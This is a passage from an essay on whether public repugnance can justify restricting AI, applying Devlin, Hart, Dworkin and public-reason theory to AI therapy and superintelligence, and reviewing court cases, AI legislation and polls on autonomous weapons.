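The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart was Devlin's main critic. Hart agreed that no society can survive without some shared morality, such as rules against violence, but noted that Devlin had offered no evidence that a society would collapse if it tolerated private acts that most people thought immoral. If Devlin meant that a society is the same thing as its present morality, any change in morality would destroy it by definition. Hart thought it more sensible to say that the society had changed. On this view, American society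 changed when people came to accept life insurance, but it was not destroyed.

Someone could adapt Devlin's argument to AI therapy by saying that caring for people in distress holds a community together, and that people who leave this care to machines will forget how to give it. This worry is more serious than a general fear of collapse. It is a prediction about harm, so the regulator could look for evidence, for instance by checking whether clients' friends and families visit them less.

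Hart also argued against banning a practice because it distresses people to know that others do it. If everyone had a right to protection from that kind of distress, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously objected to, which is hardly freedom. This applies to the $40 objectors. On Hart's view, a resident who suffers only from knowing that others use an AI therapist has a weak claim to protection, even if the suffering is intense.

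Hart also suspected Devlin of confusing two ideas: that power is safest with the majority, and that whatever the majority does with that power is beyond criticism. People who believe in democracy accept the first but don't have to accept the second. The residents may have the authority to ban AI therapy and still be wrong to do so.

Most liberal philosophers sided with Hart, though some had doubts. In *Moral reasons and the limitation of liberty*, Murphy (1999) admits to "considerable alarm" at his own growing sympathy for Devlin's attack on the harm principle. This principle, from John Stuart Mill, holds that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others.

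### Which reactions are moral convictions?

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin accepted that a community's moral convictions could matter to its legislators, but thought that Devlin misunderstood what a moral conviction is. *Objectivity in law and morality* (2014), a chapter on Dworkin's thought, traces his first arguments about moral objectivity to this attack on Devlin's use of public opinion as a test of morality.

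Dworkin argues that people who claim a moral conviction must be able to give a reason for it, and that four kinds of reason don't qualify. The first is prejudice, such as the belief that a group of people is inferior. The second is a mere emotional reaction, because a moral view is supposed to justify the emotion, not the other way around. The third is rationalization, which relies on a factual claim so implausible that it fails the standards of evidence the person applies to other subjects. The fourth is parroting, or repeating what others think. People must also be sincere and apply their reason to the other cases it covers.

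Here is how some residents might fare if the regulator asked why AI therapy is wrong.

| What the resident says | Dworkin's likely verdict |
|---|---|
| "Only losers pour their hearts out to a computer." | Prejudice |
| "It makes my skin crawl." | Mere emotional reaction |
| "It hypnotises people." | Rationalization |
| "Everybody knows it's wrong." | Parroting |
| "Someone in despair should have a person who cares about them." | Moral conviction, if applied consistently |

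The regulator could check the last resident's consistency by asking about self-help books, or about a bored human therapist who feels nothing for the client. If the resident objects to neither, the principle needs refining. The resident might say that a book never pretends to care, and that the bored therapist is failing at a job the machine cannot do at all.

Other answers are harder to classify. A resident who says the trials must be wrong is rationalizing if they would believe the same evidence about a new painkiller, but not if they always distrust trials that a company runs on its own product. Someone who says "my priest thinks it's wrong" may be parroting the priest or relying on someone whose judgment has proved good before, as people do with doctors. Dworkin expected people to think for themselves about morality, but most people have to rely on others for at least some of their moral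 views.

The filters would also exclude some people who have good reasons but, like the distracted participants in the experiments on moral dumbfounding, cannot state them on the spot. A nervous resident at a public hearing may say only "it makes my skin crawl". If the regulator applied the filters after one question, it would mostly favour educated and confident people. It should ask again, give people time to think, and let residents adopt a reason that a neighbour put better.

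The government should also question supporters of AI, since "everyone uses chatbots now" is parroting too. If the filters remove as many supporters as opponents, the balance of opinion may not change much.

Passing the filters shows that a view is a moral conviction, but not that the majority may impose it on others. The residents' principle, that people in despair should have someone who cares about them, could justify paying for more human therapists, but stopping a client from talking to a machine would need a further argument.

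### Reasons that other citizens could accept

Supporters of public reason think this further argument must appeal to reasons that citizens with different outlooks can accept. In the best-known version, the American philosopher John Rawls argued that people in a free society will always disagree about religion and what makes a life good. He thought that if one group uses the state's power to enforce its own view, it treats the others as subjects. He applied the requirement mainly to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, and let citizens argue from their religion as long as they eventually offered public reasons too.

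"God made us to comfort one another" is not a public reason for banning AI therapy, because an atheist cannot accept it. "Clients should not be deceived about whether anyone cares for them" is a public reason, but it supports a duty to inform clients more than it supports a ban. The residents' principle doesn't depend on any religion, but it depends on a view of what a good life includes, which clients who prefer the machine may reject. Philosophers who accept public reason disagree about whether such views can justify a law.

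The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objected that the requirement is unfair to religious citizens. Many of them believe they should base their political decisions on their faith, so asking them to find other grounds means asking them to be less faithful, while secular citizens can usually say what they really think. People with strong convictions they can't articulate have a similar complaint, since they may have no reasons to translate into public terms. Montaigne, for example, found torture revolting long before reformers worked out a systematic case against it.

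Defenders can reply that residents may still say anything at a hearing, and that only officials have to give public reasons for their decisions. This answers part of the objection, but residents would have little reason to speak if officials could never act on what they said. Christopher Eberle, another critic, suggests that citizens should sincerely try to find reasons others can accept, but may still vote for a law even if they find none. The residents could then vote for a ban, and the clients would have to obey it without any reason they could accept.

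Gerald Gaus and others proposed that a law can be justified if each citizen has some good reason to accept it, even if their reasons differ. A Catholic and an atheist could then support the same rule on different grounds. This approach no longer silences religious citizens, but it makes a ban on AI therapy harder to justify, because clients who have thought carefully about such therapy and want it may have no good reason to accept the ban. A rule that AI therapists must never claim to have feelings would be much easier to justify to all citizens.

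### Should experts be shielded from public fear?

Regulators make most decisions about technology, and they must deal with public fear as well as repugnance. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argued that people judge risks quickly and emotionally, worrying too much about vivid dangers and paying little attention to how likely they are. He therefore wanted governments to protect regulators from public pressure and have experts set the rules using cost-benefit analysis.

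In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied that people's fears often express their values. Some people may fear guns because they dislike the kind of society guns represent to them, and others may fear gun control because they don't want to live in a society where people depend on the police. Experts who respond to such fears only by correcting factual errors may discard citizens' ideas of a good society. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), Kahan and Slovic added that officials who are really committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss these views as faulty reasoning.

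The disagreement is partly about emotion. In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Kahan attributes to Sunstein the theory that emotion is a shortcut people use when they lack the time or skill to calculate. Kahan's own theory is that emotion helps people perceive what matters to them. He draws on Martha Nussbaum's view that emotions are judgments of value, so that a person who felt no grief at a friend's death would be missing something about what the friend was worth. Nussbaum still condemns disgust as a basis for law, so one can accept her general view of emotion without trusting every emotion.

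If Sunstein's theory were complete, people who are better with numbers should agree more about risks. In a later experiment on gun control, Kahan and other colleagues found that these people were instead more divided along party lines when they interpreted the same data. This is evidence against blaming disagreement on lazy thinking, but it gives little support to the idea that these people were perceiving something, because many of them used their skill to reach the answer their side preferred.

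Sunstein argued that democracies should respond to people's values but not to their blunders. But a single remark can contain both. A resident who says that an AI therapist will miss the signs of a planned suicide may be wrong about the machine, but may also mean that somebody should watch over a person in danger. The regulator could separate the two by showing the resident the AI's trial results and asking whether they still object. Their answer would show whether the objection rested on a value or a factual error.

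Citizens disagree about what a good society is like, and a government that openly chose among their visions could start a bitter fight over whose way of life the law endorses. A government can avoid this by using cost-benefit analysis to justify its decisions in terms of money and deaths. Kahan made a large concession to Sunstein in a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), suggesting that this might be the best defence of Sunstein's position. A regulator who rejects AI therapy "because the trials were too short" gives the therapy's supporters less to resent than one who rejects it "because decent people don't live like that". But if the second reason is the real one, the regulator is misleading the public, and the company that makes the therapy will waste money on longer trials.

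By 2017, when he wrote with Posner, Sunstein was willing to let agencies count moral commitments that people would pay to protect. This partly answers Kahan, since the calculation now includes citizens' values. But it weights those values by how much people would pay, so a rich resident's values count for more than a poor one's, whereas in an election each would have one vote.

### The demand for "strong public buy-in"

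In October 2025, a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon called for a ban on superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, organised their Statement on Superintelligence and defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Over 50,000 people signed the statement, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

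The signatories want the ban to stay until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". In the press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". His description covers only the scientific condition. If scientists unanimously declared superintelligence safe and the public still didn't want it, the ban would continue. The public would not have to give a reason, so repugnance would be enough to keep the ban in place.

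One condition could easily be met without the other. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and those people might accept it afterwards. But when Blue Rose Research polled about 2,000 Americans on futures that AI companies would regard as successful, 59% rejected a world run by superintelligent AI and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, interprets the results as a rejection of "AI gone right". Some respondents may not have believed that it would go right, which is a problem with any survey that asks people to imagine a benefit. Still, 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all, and a safety test alone seems unlikely to win them over.

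The statement doesn't specify whose buy-in would be enough or how to measure it. Hardin quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claiming that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The figure seems to come from the finding that only 5% support the current unregulated development of AI, but someone can want regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first. If a legislature adopted the condition, it would need to establish buy-in through a procedure, such as a referendum or its own vote, rather than polls. It would also have to decide whether Americans could consent on behalf of Indians and Nigerians, who would live with the result too.

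In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich opposes the call for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that such participation does not answer any real demand for legitimacy and duplicates institutions that democracies already have. It also takes time and money, which can create new injustices because some people have less of both to spare. He adds that the public can overlook moral problems, and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it. He would rather make existing government agencies more democratic.

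*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) describes eight of the arguments made by sceptics of democratizing AI as misconceptions. The dispute also depends on what "democratic" means. *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* (Masley) warns against thinking that democracy means finding out what the good majority believes and pushing everyone else to live by it.

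Himmelreich's objections are stronger against public votes on AI therapy than against the buy-in condition. States already have legislatures and licensing boards to regulate therapy, and a citizens' vote on every new health product would exhaust voters. Under the statement, by contrast, the public would make only one decision, on a technology that the signatories expect to change who holds power in the world. That creates a demand for legitimacy that no existing institution clearly has the authority to meet.

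### When nobody can opt out

Teslo argues that it is unfair to impose something as momentous as superintelligence on people who have no say in it. AI therapy isn't imposed in this way, because people who dislike it can stay with a human therapist. This suggests that developers need public consent for superintelligence but not for AI therapy.

The principle needs limits. Nobody could opt out of living in a world with cars, contraception or the internet, and few people think inventors should have held a vote first. A ban also affects everyone. If superintelligence would have cured a disease, patients who wanted to take the risk cannot opt out of the ban. So changing society for people who don't use a technology can't be enough to justify banning it.

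Two differences seem to give a majority more authority to refuse superintelligence than to refuse AI therapy, even if its repugnance is equally poor evidence in both cases. The first is how much control people keep over their own lives. A person who never drove could still vote, work and make plans among drivers, but if a superintelligence made the major decisions, even people who never used it would have lost their say in how they live. The second is whether people can change their minds. A country that goes ahead with superintelligence may be unable to go back, while one that waits ten years can still go ahead afterwards, although some people will have died waiting.

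However, the choice of an AI therapist may not stay private. If insurers find machines cheaper, they may stop paying for human therapists, and residents who could once opt out would have to talk to a machine or go without help. They would be objecting to their own situation, so Hart's reply about distress at other people's choices would no longer apply. A legislature could prevent this without a ban by requiring insurers to keep paying for human therapists. Residents who still wanted a ban would have to justify it by how AI therapy affects the clients who choose it.

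No such arrangement is available for superintelligence, so people who lost a vote on it would have nowhere to go to avoid it. If 60% of people voted in favour, the other 40% would have to live with superintelligence without having consented to it, even if the vote was fair.

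## How have courts and legislatures treated public repugnance?

When a legislature bans something that voters find repugnant, the people it harms often challenge the ban in court. Judges must then decide what proves that the public's objection is moral, and whether a moral objection is enough. They have done so in disputes over seal fur, genetically engineered mice and seeds, and sex between men.

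### A moral objection to seal hunting

In 2009 the European Union (EU) banned the sale of seal products because many Europeans thought the hunts were cruel. It made exceptions for hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, for small hunts meant to manage marine resources, and for goods travellers bring home for their own use. Inuit do most of the hunting in Greenland, while most hunts in Canada and Norway are commercial, so the EU kept out Canadian and Norwegian products but let in Greenland's. Canada and Norway complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules forbid members to favour one country's goods over another's.

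WTO members may break that rule if a measure is "necessary to protect public morals", which WTO panels define as a community's standards of right and wrong conduct. To find out whether Europeans had such a standard about seals, a panel read the ban, its legislative record, and other European animal welfare laws. The EU also submitted opinion surveys, but the panel found these informative only "to a limited extent". In *European Communities* (2014), the WTO Appellate Body agreed that the ban protected public morals.

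Canada had argued that seals suffer no more than animals in the slaughterhouses and deer hunts that Europeans tolerate. The Appellate Body answered that a WTO member may protect some animals more than others, even if it has the same moral concern for them. The EU also did not have to define exactly how much suffering was too much, or prove a "risk" to morals, since scientific methods for assessing health risks are little help in identifying what people think is right. By this reasoning, a government defending a ban on AI therapy would not have to show that it also forbids everything equally bad.

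The EU still lost, because of the Inuit exception. Inuit hunts can cause seals the same pain, and the EU could not explain why protecting Inuit livelihoods stopped it from doing more for the seals in those hunts. It had left terms such as "subsistence" so vague that commercial hunters might pass their products off as Inuit ones. It had also helped Greenland's Inuit use the exception more than it had helped Canada's. In 2015 the EU kept the ban, dropped the exception for managing marine resources, and required Inuit hunters to hunt with due regard for animal welfare.

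The panel's evidence was partly circular, because it used the ban and the debates about it to establish the morality that justified the ban. A legislature can therefore supply much of its own proof. The other animal welfare laws are more convincing evidence because legislators did not pass them to defend a ban on seal products. A state that banned AI therapy could likewise point to its old licensing laws. These would show a settled view that therapists should be competent, but not that they should be human, because until recently nobody had to choose between human and AI therapists.

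### Patents on mice and plants

Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention bars patents on inventions whose use would be contrary to morality or to "ordre public", which covers public safety and the environment. Refusing a patent only denies the inventor the right to stop others from using the invention. It does not ban the invention, so even a successful objection gives little comfort to people who find it repugnant.

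The best-known case concerned the oncomouse, which Harvard researchers had genetically engineered to develop cancer. In 1990 a board of appeal at the European Patent Office told the examiners to weigh the animals' suffering and any environmental risks against the invention's usefulness to mankind. The examiners granted the patent in 1992. After years of opposition, another board limited it to mice in 2004, because the evidence of medical benefit did not extend to other rodents. This balancing test includes the mouse's pain, but it cannot accommodate a protected value. Someone who believes that nobody should design an animal to fall ill would object to weighing the harms against the benefits at all.

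In 1995, a European Patent Office board considered whether opinion polls could show that a patent was immoral. Greenpeace had opposed Plant Genetic Systems' patent on plants that could survive a weedkiller, citing a survey in which 82% of Swedish farmers were against genetic engineering and a Swiss poll in which 69% of people opposed patents on animals and plants. *Decision of Technical Board of Appeal 3.3.4 dated 21 February 1995* (1995) defined morality by the accepted norms that are "deeply rooted in a particular culture", and held that polls cannot settle what those norms are. The board reasoned that poll results can change quickly and depend on how questions are worded, and that farmers have interests of their own. Neither poll had asked about this invention, and the office could hardly commission a new poll for every disputed patent. The board added that even a clear majority against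 a patent would not be enough to show that it was immoral.

Cusimano and colleagues' later experiment with different answer options supports the board's distrust of polls. But the board never said what evidence would have been better. Instead, it made its own moral argument that genetic engineers and traditional breeders both aim to improve plants by changing their genes, so neither activity is more immoral than the other. Greenpeace's supporters could reply that the means matter as well as the aim.

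Greenpeace's environmental objection failed too, because its documents showed that the plants might cause damage but not that damage was likely. In *T 0356/93 (Plant cells)* (1995), the board narrowed the patent only because the convention does not allow patents on plant varieties.

The board that limited the oncomouse patent in 2004 again gave polls very little weight. According to the European Patent Office's *Assessment of an objection according to Article 53(a) EPC*, the board also said that no single definition of morality, such as an economic or religious one, is an accepted standard in European culture. If that is right, opponents of a patent have a very hard task, because they must prove that the whole culture shares a norm and cannot rely on polls to do so.

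### Modified seed in Poland and Italy

The European Commission sued Poland over a 2006 law that banned the sale of genetically modified seed, because EU rules allowed approved seed to circulate freely. In *Les allégations éthiques et religieuses de la Pologne ne suffisent pas*, Furet (2009) explains that Poland defended the law on ethical and religious grounds, appealing to a Christian conception of life. Its lawyers said that Poles are well known to value Catholic teaching, and that the majority parties in parliament had called for respect for it. They added that most members of parliament lack scientific training, so faith had probably influenced them more than technical risk assessments.

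In *Commission of the European Communities v Republic of Poland* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Poland's moral defence of the law. Before the case reached court, Poland had defended the law mainly as protecting health and the environment. The judges held that Poland had to prove that morality was the law's real purpose, and had not done so. They left open whether a proven moral purpose would have justified the law.

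Five years earlier, in *Omega*, the same court had accepted a moral ground. The authorities in Bonn had banned a game in which players shot at each other with laser guns, because they thought playing at killing people offended human dignity. The court allowed the ban even though other countries permitted such games. Bonn had objected on moral grounds from the start and could point to the protection of dignity in the German constitution, whereas Poland had changed its reasons and could cite only the general religiosity of its people.

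European governments then found a political solution in a 2015 directive, which let a government ask for its territory to be left out of a company's permission to grow a modified crop. If the company did not object within 30 days, nobody could grow the crop there, and the government did not have to give a reason. If the company objected, the government could still ban the crop on grounds such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. It could also cite "public policy", the ground closest to morality, but only together with another ground. Poland and Italy used the directive to keep modified crops out.

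An Italian farmer planted genetically modified maize despite Italy's ban and challenged the ban in court. In February 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld both the ban and the procedure behind it (*Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified*, 2026). The company had consented by staying silent, and the farmer's consent was not required.

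In 2009 Poland failed to prove that its citizens' objection to genetically modified crops was moral. A 2015 EU directive removed the need for that proof by giving each government the authority to decide whether to allow these crops in its own fields. The directive covers only cultivation, so governments cannot use it to stop shops from selling approved genetically modified food.

### Private conduct and the criminal law

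In 1998, police in Houston arrested John Lawrence and Tyron Garner for having sex in Lawrence's flat, under a Texas law that banned certain sexual acts only between people of the same sex. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003). Writing for the majority, Justice Anthony Kennedy accepted that many people condemned homosexuality out of "profound and deep convictions". But he held, as Hart had argued against Devlin, that a majority may not use the criminal law to impose such convictions on everyone. He added that a long tradition of calling a practice immoral is not a sufficient reason to ban it.

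Texas could show much of what the European tribunals had looked for. Disapproval of homosexuality was old and widespread, and American legislators had written it into statutes for generations, although Kennedy noted that states began to single out same-sex couples only in the 1970s. So even a settled public standard may not be enough to justify a law that reaches this far into private life.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result for a narrower reason. Texas punished gay couples for acts that it allowed other couples, and O'Connor thought that moral disapproval of a group could not justify treating its members worse. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the ruling would undermine laws against bigamy, adult incest and obscenity. Most of those laws have survived, but lower courts have disagreed about whether morality alone can still justify a law. In 2007 one federal appeals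 court upheld Alabama's ban on selling sex toys, and in 2008 another struck down a similar ban in Texas.

A client who wanted AI therapy might cite *Lawrence*, since what a person tells a therapist is very private. But a state that stops a company from selling AI therapy is regulating business, and American courts usually uphold business regulations if any legitimate purpose could support them. Preventing bad therapy is clearly a legitimate purpose. The company would have a better chance if it persuaded a court that the ban restricted speech. Either way, legislators who expect a lawsuit have good reason to say they are preventing harm, even if repugnance motivated them.

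### The reasons legislators give for restricting AI

The Illinois Act on AI therapy became law on 1 August 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806*. Its stated purpose is to protect clients from unqualified providers. One supporter, Representative Barbara Hernandez, also objected to deception. She asked readers to imagine someone with severe stomach pain getting a diagnosis from "some chatbot imitating a real doctor", in the Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez backs AI healthcare reform bill* (2025).

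Neither ground covers everything Illinois banned. A company may not offer therapy even through a chatbot that says plainly that it is a chatbot, or through one that has done well in every trial. The exceptions are informative, as they were in the seal case. In the purpose clause, the Illinois General Assembly promises to respect "community-based and faith-based mental health support", and the Act exempts religious counselling and peer support. These exemptions fit the stated purpose, since a pastor who comforts a depressed parishioner does not usually claim to be a therapist, but they would fit equally well with the view that comfort should come from a person.

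The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, the bill would declare AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes and bar them from being legal persons, marrying humans or other AIs, or serving as company directors. The Daily Dot's *Proposed Ohio law would block AI from doing this one very human* reports that it would also stop AI from owning property or acting as a legal proxy. Meeker's (2025) *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* adds that it would place duties on the developers, manufacturers and owners of AI systems. The bill opens with definitions rather than a statement of purpose, so evidence of its aims has to come from its supporters. Its sponsor, Representative Thad Claggett, was worried about AI gaining a spouse's powers, such as making medical or financial decisions for someone, and told reporters that he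 was not thinking of robots walking down the aisle.

These are practical concerns about who controls and answers for important decisions. But Ohio could deny AI a power of attorney without mentioning marriage or deciding whether AI is conscious. Whether any AI can feel is a question of fact that a vote cannot settle. If scientists found good evidence that some system was sentient, Ohio's courts would have to ignore that evidence until legislators changed the law.

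The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists two committee hearings, in October and November 2025, where only supporters testified. By April 2026 the committee had still not sent the bill to the full House, according to the Ohio House of Representatives. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the legislature's session ends on 31 December.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices outright, including AI that manipulates people into harming themselves or others, systems that score citizens on their social behaviour, and emotion recognition at work and in schools. The bans date from 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's *Recital 28*, part of the Act's preamble, calls the practices "particularly harmful and abusive" and contrary to values such as human dignity, freedom and equality.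 According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the EU bans a practice when nobody can use it without endangering fundamental rights and values.

The list does not match what people find most repugnant. Friis and Riley found that Americans most wanted to keep clergy, childcare workers and therapists human, and the EU has not banned AI from any of these jobs. Europeans may feel differently, but the details of Article 5 also suggest that lawmakers were not mainly forbidding things they thought wrong in themselves. For example, employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and the ban on manipulation covers only manipulation that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

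In 2026 the EU added two prohibitions to the AI Act, set to take effect from 2 December (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). One covers "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, said that in this battle "dignity should always be on the winning side" (Euronews, 2026). In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators call such images sexual violence and mention lasting psychological harm as well as dignity.

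They based this prohibition on the wrong done to the person in the picture. It doesn't apply if that person has explicitly consented, or if the image is an obvious cartoon. A company that sells a general image generator breaks the rule only if such images are a foreseeable result and it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The prohibition therefore only partly satisfies people who find all AI pornography repugnant.

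The other new prohibition covers AI that generates sexual abuse material involving children, including wholly synthetic images. Because those images show no real child, legislators justified banning them on the ground that such material may normalise sexual violence against children. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2002. Although few things are more widely abhorred, the court struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography because the government had shown only a remote link to the abuse of real children. Congress passed a narrower ban the next year.

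### Does it matter how strongly people feel?

None of these tribunals measured how strongly the public felt, and the Supreme Court twice ruled against very strong public feeling. Parties did better when they could point to a written public standard they had relied on from the start. The EU and Bonn could do this, but Poland and Greenpeace could not.

These are a few famous cases under very different laws, however, and two don't fit the pattern. Texas lost despite having an old public standard, while the governments that used the 2015 directive won without having to prove one. The difference may be whether the restriction conflicted with someone's rights or legal claims. Canada had a right to trade, Plant Genetic Systems had a claim to a patent, and Lawrence had a right to be left alone at home, so judges asked whether a moral objection was good enough to override them. A legislature that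 acts within its powers and breaches nobody's legal rights can restrict a practice without proving what its voters believe.

The WTO let Europeans care more about seals than about deer, but faulted them for treating some hunters better than others without a good reason. O'Connor's objection in *Lawrence* also concerned fairness between people, not whether the public's moral views were consistent. On this reasoning, a state could ban AI therapists while allowing AI lawyers, even if its residents couldn't explain the difference. It would have much more difficulty defending a law that banned out-of-state companies' AI therapists but allowed those of local companies.

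### Translating a moral objection or disguising it

Legislators' legal incentives to state a moral purpose vary by jurisdiction. Being open about its moral purpose helped the EU at the WTO, and Poland suffered for giving moral reasons late. In the United States, legislators are safer talking about harm. Two legislatures with identical motives might therefore write quite different purpose clauses, so a clause is weak evidence of legislators' motives.

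Talking about harm can still improve a law if it makes legislators say who is wronged and how, and they then write the rule to match. The EU's rule on nudification, for example, turned a common revulsion into a requirement of consent, which protects victims and leaves alone people who agree to such images. Residents who call AI therapy "just wrong" might similarly decide that they object to clients being misled about whether anyone cares. A law requiring companies to tell clients the truth would then express that objection better than a ban.

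If legislators would keep a ban after the harm they cited had gone, that harm is a pretext. They can guard against this by writing into the law when the ban would no longer apply, for instance by letting companies apply for a licence once an AI therapist has passed independent trials. Illinois's 2025 ban on AI therapy has no such provision, but that doesn't show that its legislators were hiding a moral objection. They may have thought that no AI was close to qualifying, and they can amend the Act later. Their reasons would be clearer if a company brought them excellent trial results and asked for a way to get a licence. If they raised a new danger each time the company answered the last one, the harm they originally cited was probably not their main reason.

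Such a disguise wastes the company's money on trials, and it could also hurt the residents who want the ban. They may believe that a suffering person is owed human attention, but if their representatives talk only about unqualified providers, nobody debates that belief. And once an AI therapist does qualify, the Act's stated purpose will no longer be a reason to keep the ban.

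## Does public revulsion count against autonomous weapons?

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Many people say that such killing is wrong in itself. Opponents of these weapons can turn that view into a legal argument, unlike opponents of AI therapy, because the law of war contains a provision that mentions the public's conscience. Campaigners for a ban have used opinion polls to invoke that provision.

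### The Martens Clause

Friedrich Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed the Martens Clause in 1899 at a peace conference in The Hague, where governments were writing down the rules of war but could not agree on all of them. He wanted to stop armies from treating gaps in the rules as permission. The modern version is in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Where no treaty applies, it keeps civilians and soldiers under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

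No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the Martens Clause seems to cover them, but lawyers disagree about its legal effect. On the broadest reading, a weapon that offends the public conscience is already illegal. On the narrowest, the clause means only that the rest of international law still binds armies, and public revulsion alone doesn't make a weapon illegal.

In practice, public conscience has mostly been a reason for governments to write new rules. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines mentions public conscience in its preamble, but banning the mines still took a treaty, which binds only the countries that joined. In 1996 the International Court of Justice praised the Martens Clause, which appeals to public conscience, as an effective way to deal with new military technology. Yet although few weapons horrify more people than nuclear weapons, the court did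 not rule that using them would be illegal in every circumstance.

The clause also leaves open whose conscience matters and how to find out what it dictates. In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, Millar and Moon (2015) read the clause as giving the public a say on new weapons, though they criticise the design of many polls. A more traditional lawyer might instead consult the writings of other international lawyers, or what governments say on behalf of their people.

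### What the polls found

The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that 55% opposed autonomous weapons, including 39% who were strongly opposed. The polling company Ipsos then polled people in many countries. In the first poll, in January 2017, 56% were opposed, according to Amnesty International (2019). Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports the next poll, in which 61% were opposed and 22% were in favour. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that in a third poll, in December 2020, 62% of people in 28 countries were opposed, 21% were in favour and 17% were unsure.

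The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, commissioned the third poll, and its members have used such results to pressure governments. Amnesty International called the states blocking a ban "totally out of step with public opinion". Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019) presents the second poll as a sign of rising public expectations. That reading is doubtful, because Ipsos had added three countries since the first poll, and opposition hardly changed in the third.

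Campaigners could also cite opponents' reasons for opposing the weapons. In both later polls, 66% of opponents agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". This was about 41% of everyone asked in the third poll. More than half of opponents also said that the weapons would be unaccountable, which means many chose more than one reason. But Ipsos didn't ask them whether a weapon that killed fewer civilians would change their minds.

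Opinion also varied by country and age. In the 2018 poll, half of Indians supported using the weapons and 37% opposed it, while Israelis were evenly split, with 41% on each side. China had more opponents than the United States (60% against 52%) but also more supporters (32% against 24%), because fewer Chinese respondents were undecided. In the 2017 poll, Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, 29% of people under 35 worldwide were in favour, compared with 18% of those aged 50 to 64.

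Public opinion looks less hostile in newer results. *Beyond Killer Robots* surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, after nearly four years of drone warfare in Ukraine. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. In every country they gave the lowest average score to an AI defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but that average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

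The war may have softened opinion, but the wording probably mattered too. A "defence system" that destroys "units" sounds better than a weapon that kills people, and Ipsos had asked about lethal weapons that choose their own targets. The two surveys are too different to show a trend.

The 2026 survey shows that the moral objection is specific. People who said that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept the fully autonomous system, but their views on military AI as a whole were about the same as other people's. They did not object to software that reads satellite pictures. So a government can't dismiss their objection as a general dislike of AI. However, whether someone thought AI was good for society predicted their view of the autonomous system about four times as strongly as this moral objection did.

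### How many mistakes would change your mind?

Michael Horowitz, another American political scientist, suspected that people would be more accepting of autonomous weapons if they had a reason to want them. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) replicated Carpenter's basic finding, but opposition fell among respondents who were told about situations in which the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives.

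In June 2022, Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues gave 999 Americans a choice that also involved civilians. In their experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a United Nations force in Nigeria suspects that insurgents have a training camp in a village. The commander can send a drone whose human pilot chooses what to hit, or one whose computer program does. Either might mistake villagers for insurgents, and different groups of participants read different things about how likely that was.

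| Risk of hitting civilians by mistake | Participants who chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | About 13% |
| Slightly higher with the human pilot | About 60% |
| Much higher with the human pilot | About 65% |

Only the 7% is the researchers' own figure. The others are rough estimates from their odds ratios, and the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

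When the risks were equal, nearly nine in ten people wanted the human pilot. Some may not have believed that the risks were equal. In a separate survey, 300 people who had read nothing about risk guessed that the autonomous drone would pick the wrong target 55% of the time and the piloted one 37%. But even people who guessed that the risks were about the same tended to prefer the pilot, so they apparently cared about something besides accuracy. They didn't care about it very much, since most people chose the autonomous drone when it posed a slightly lower risk to civilians.

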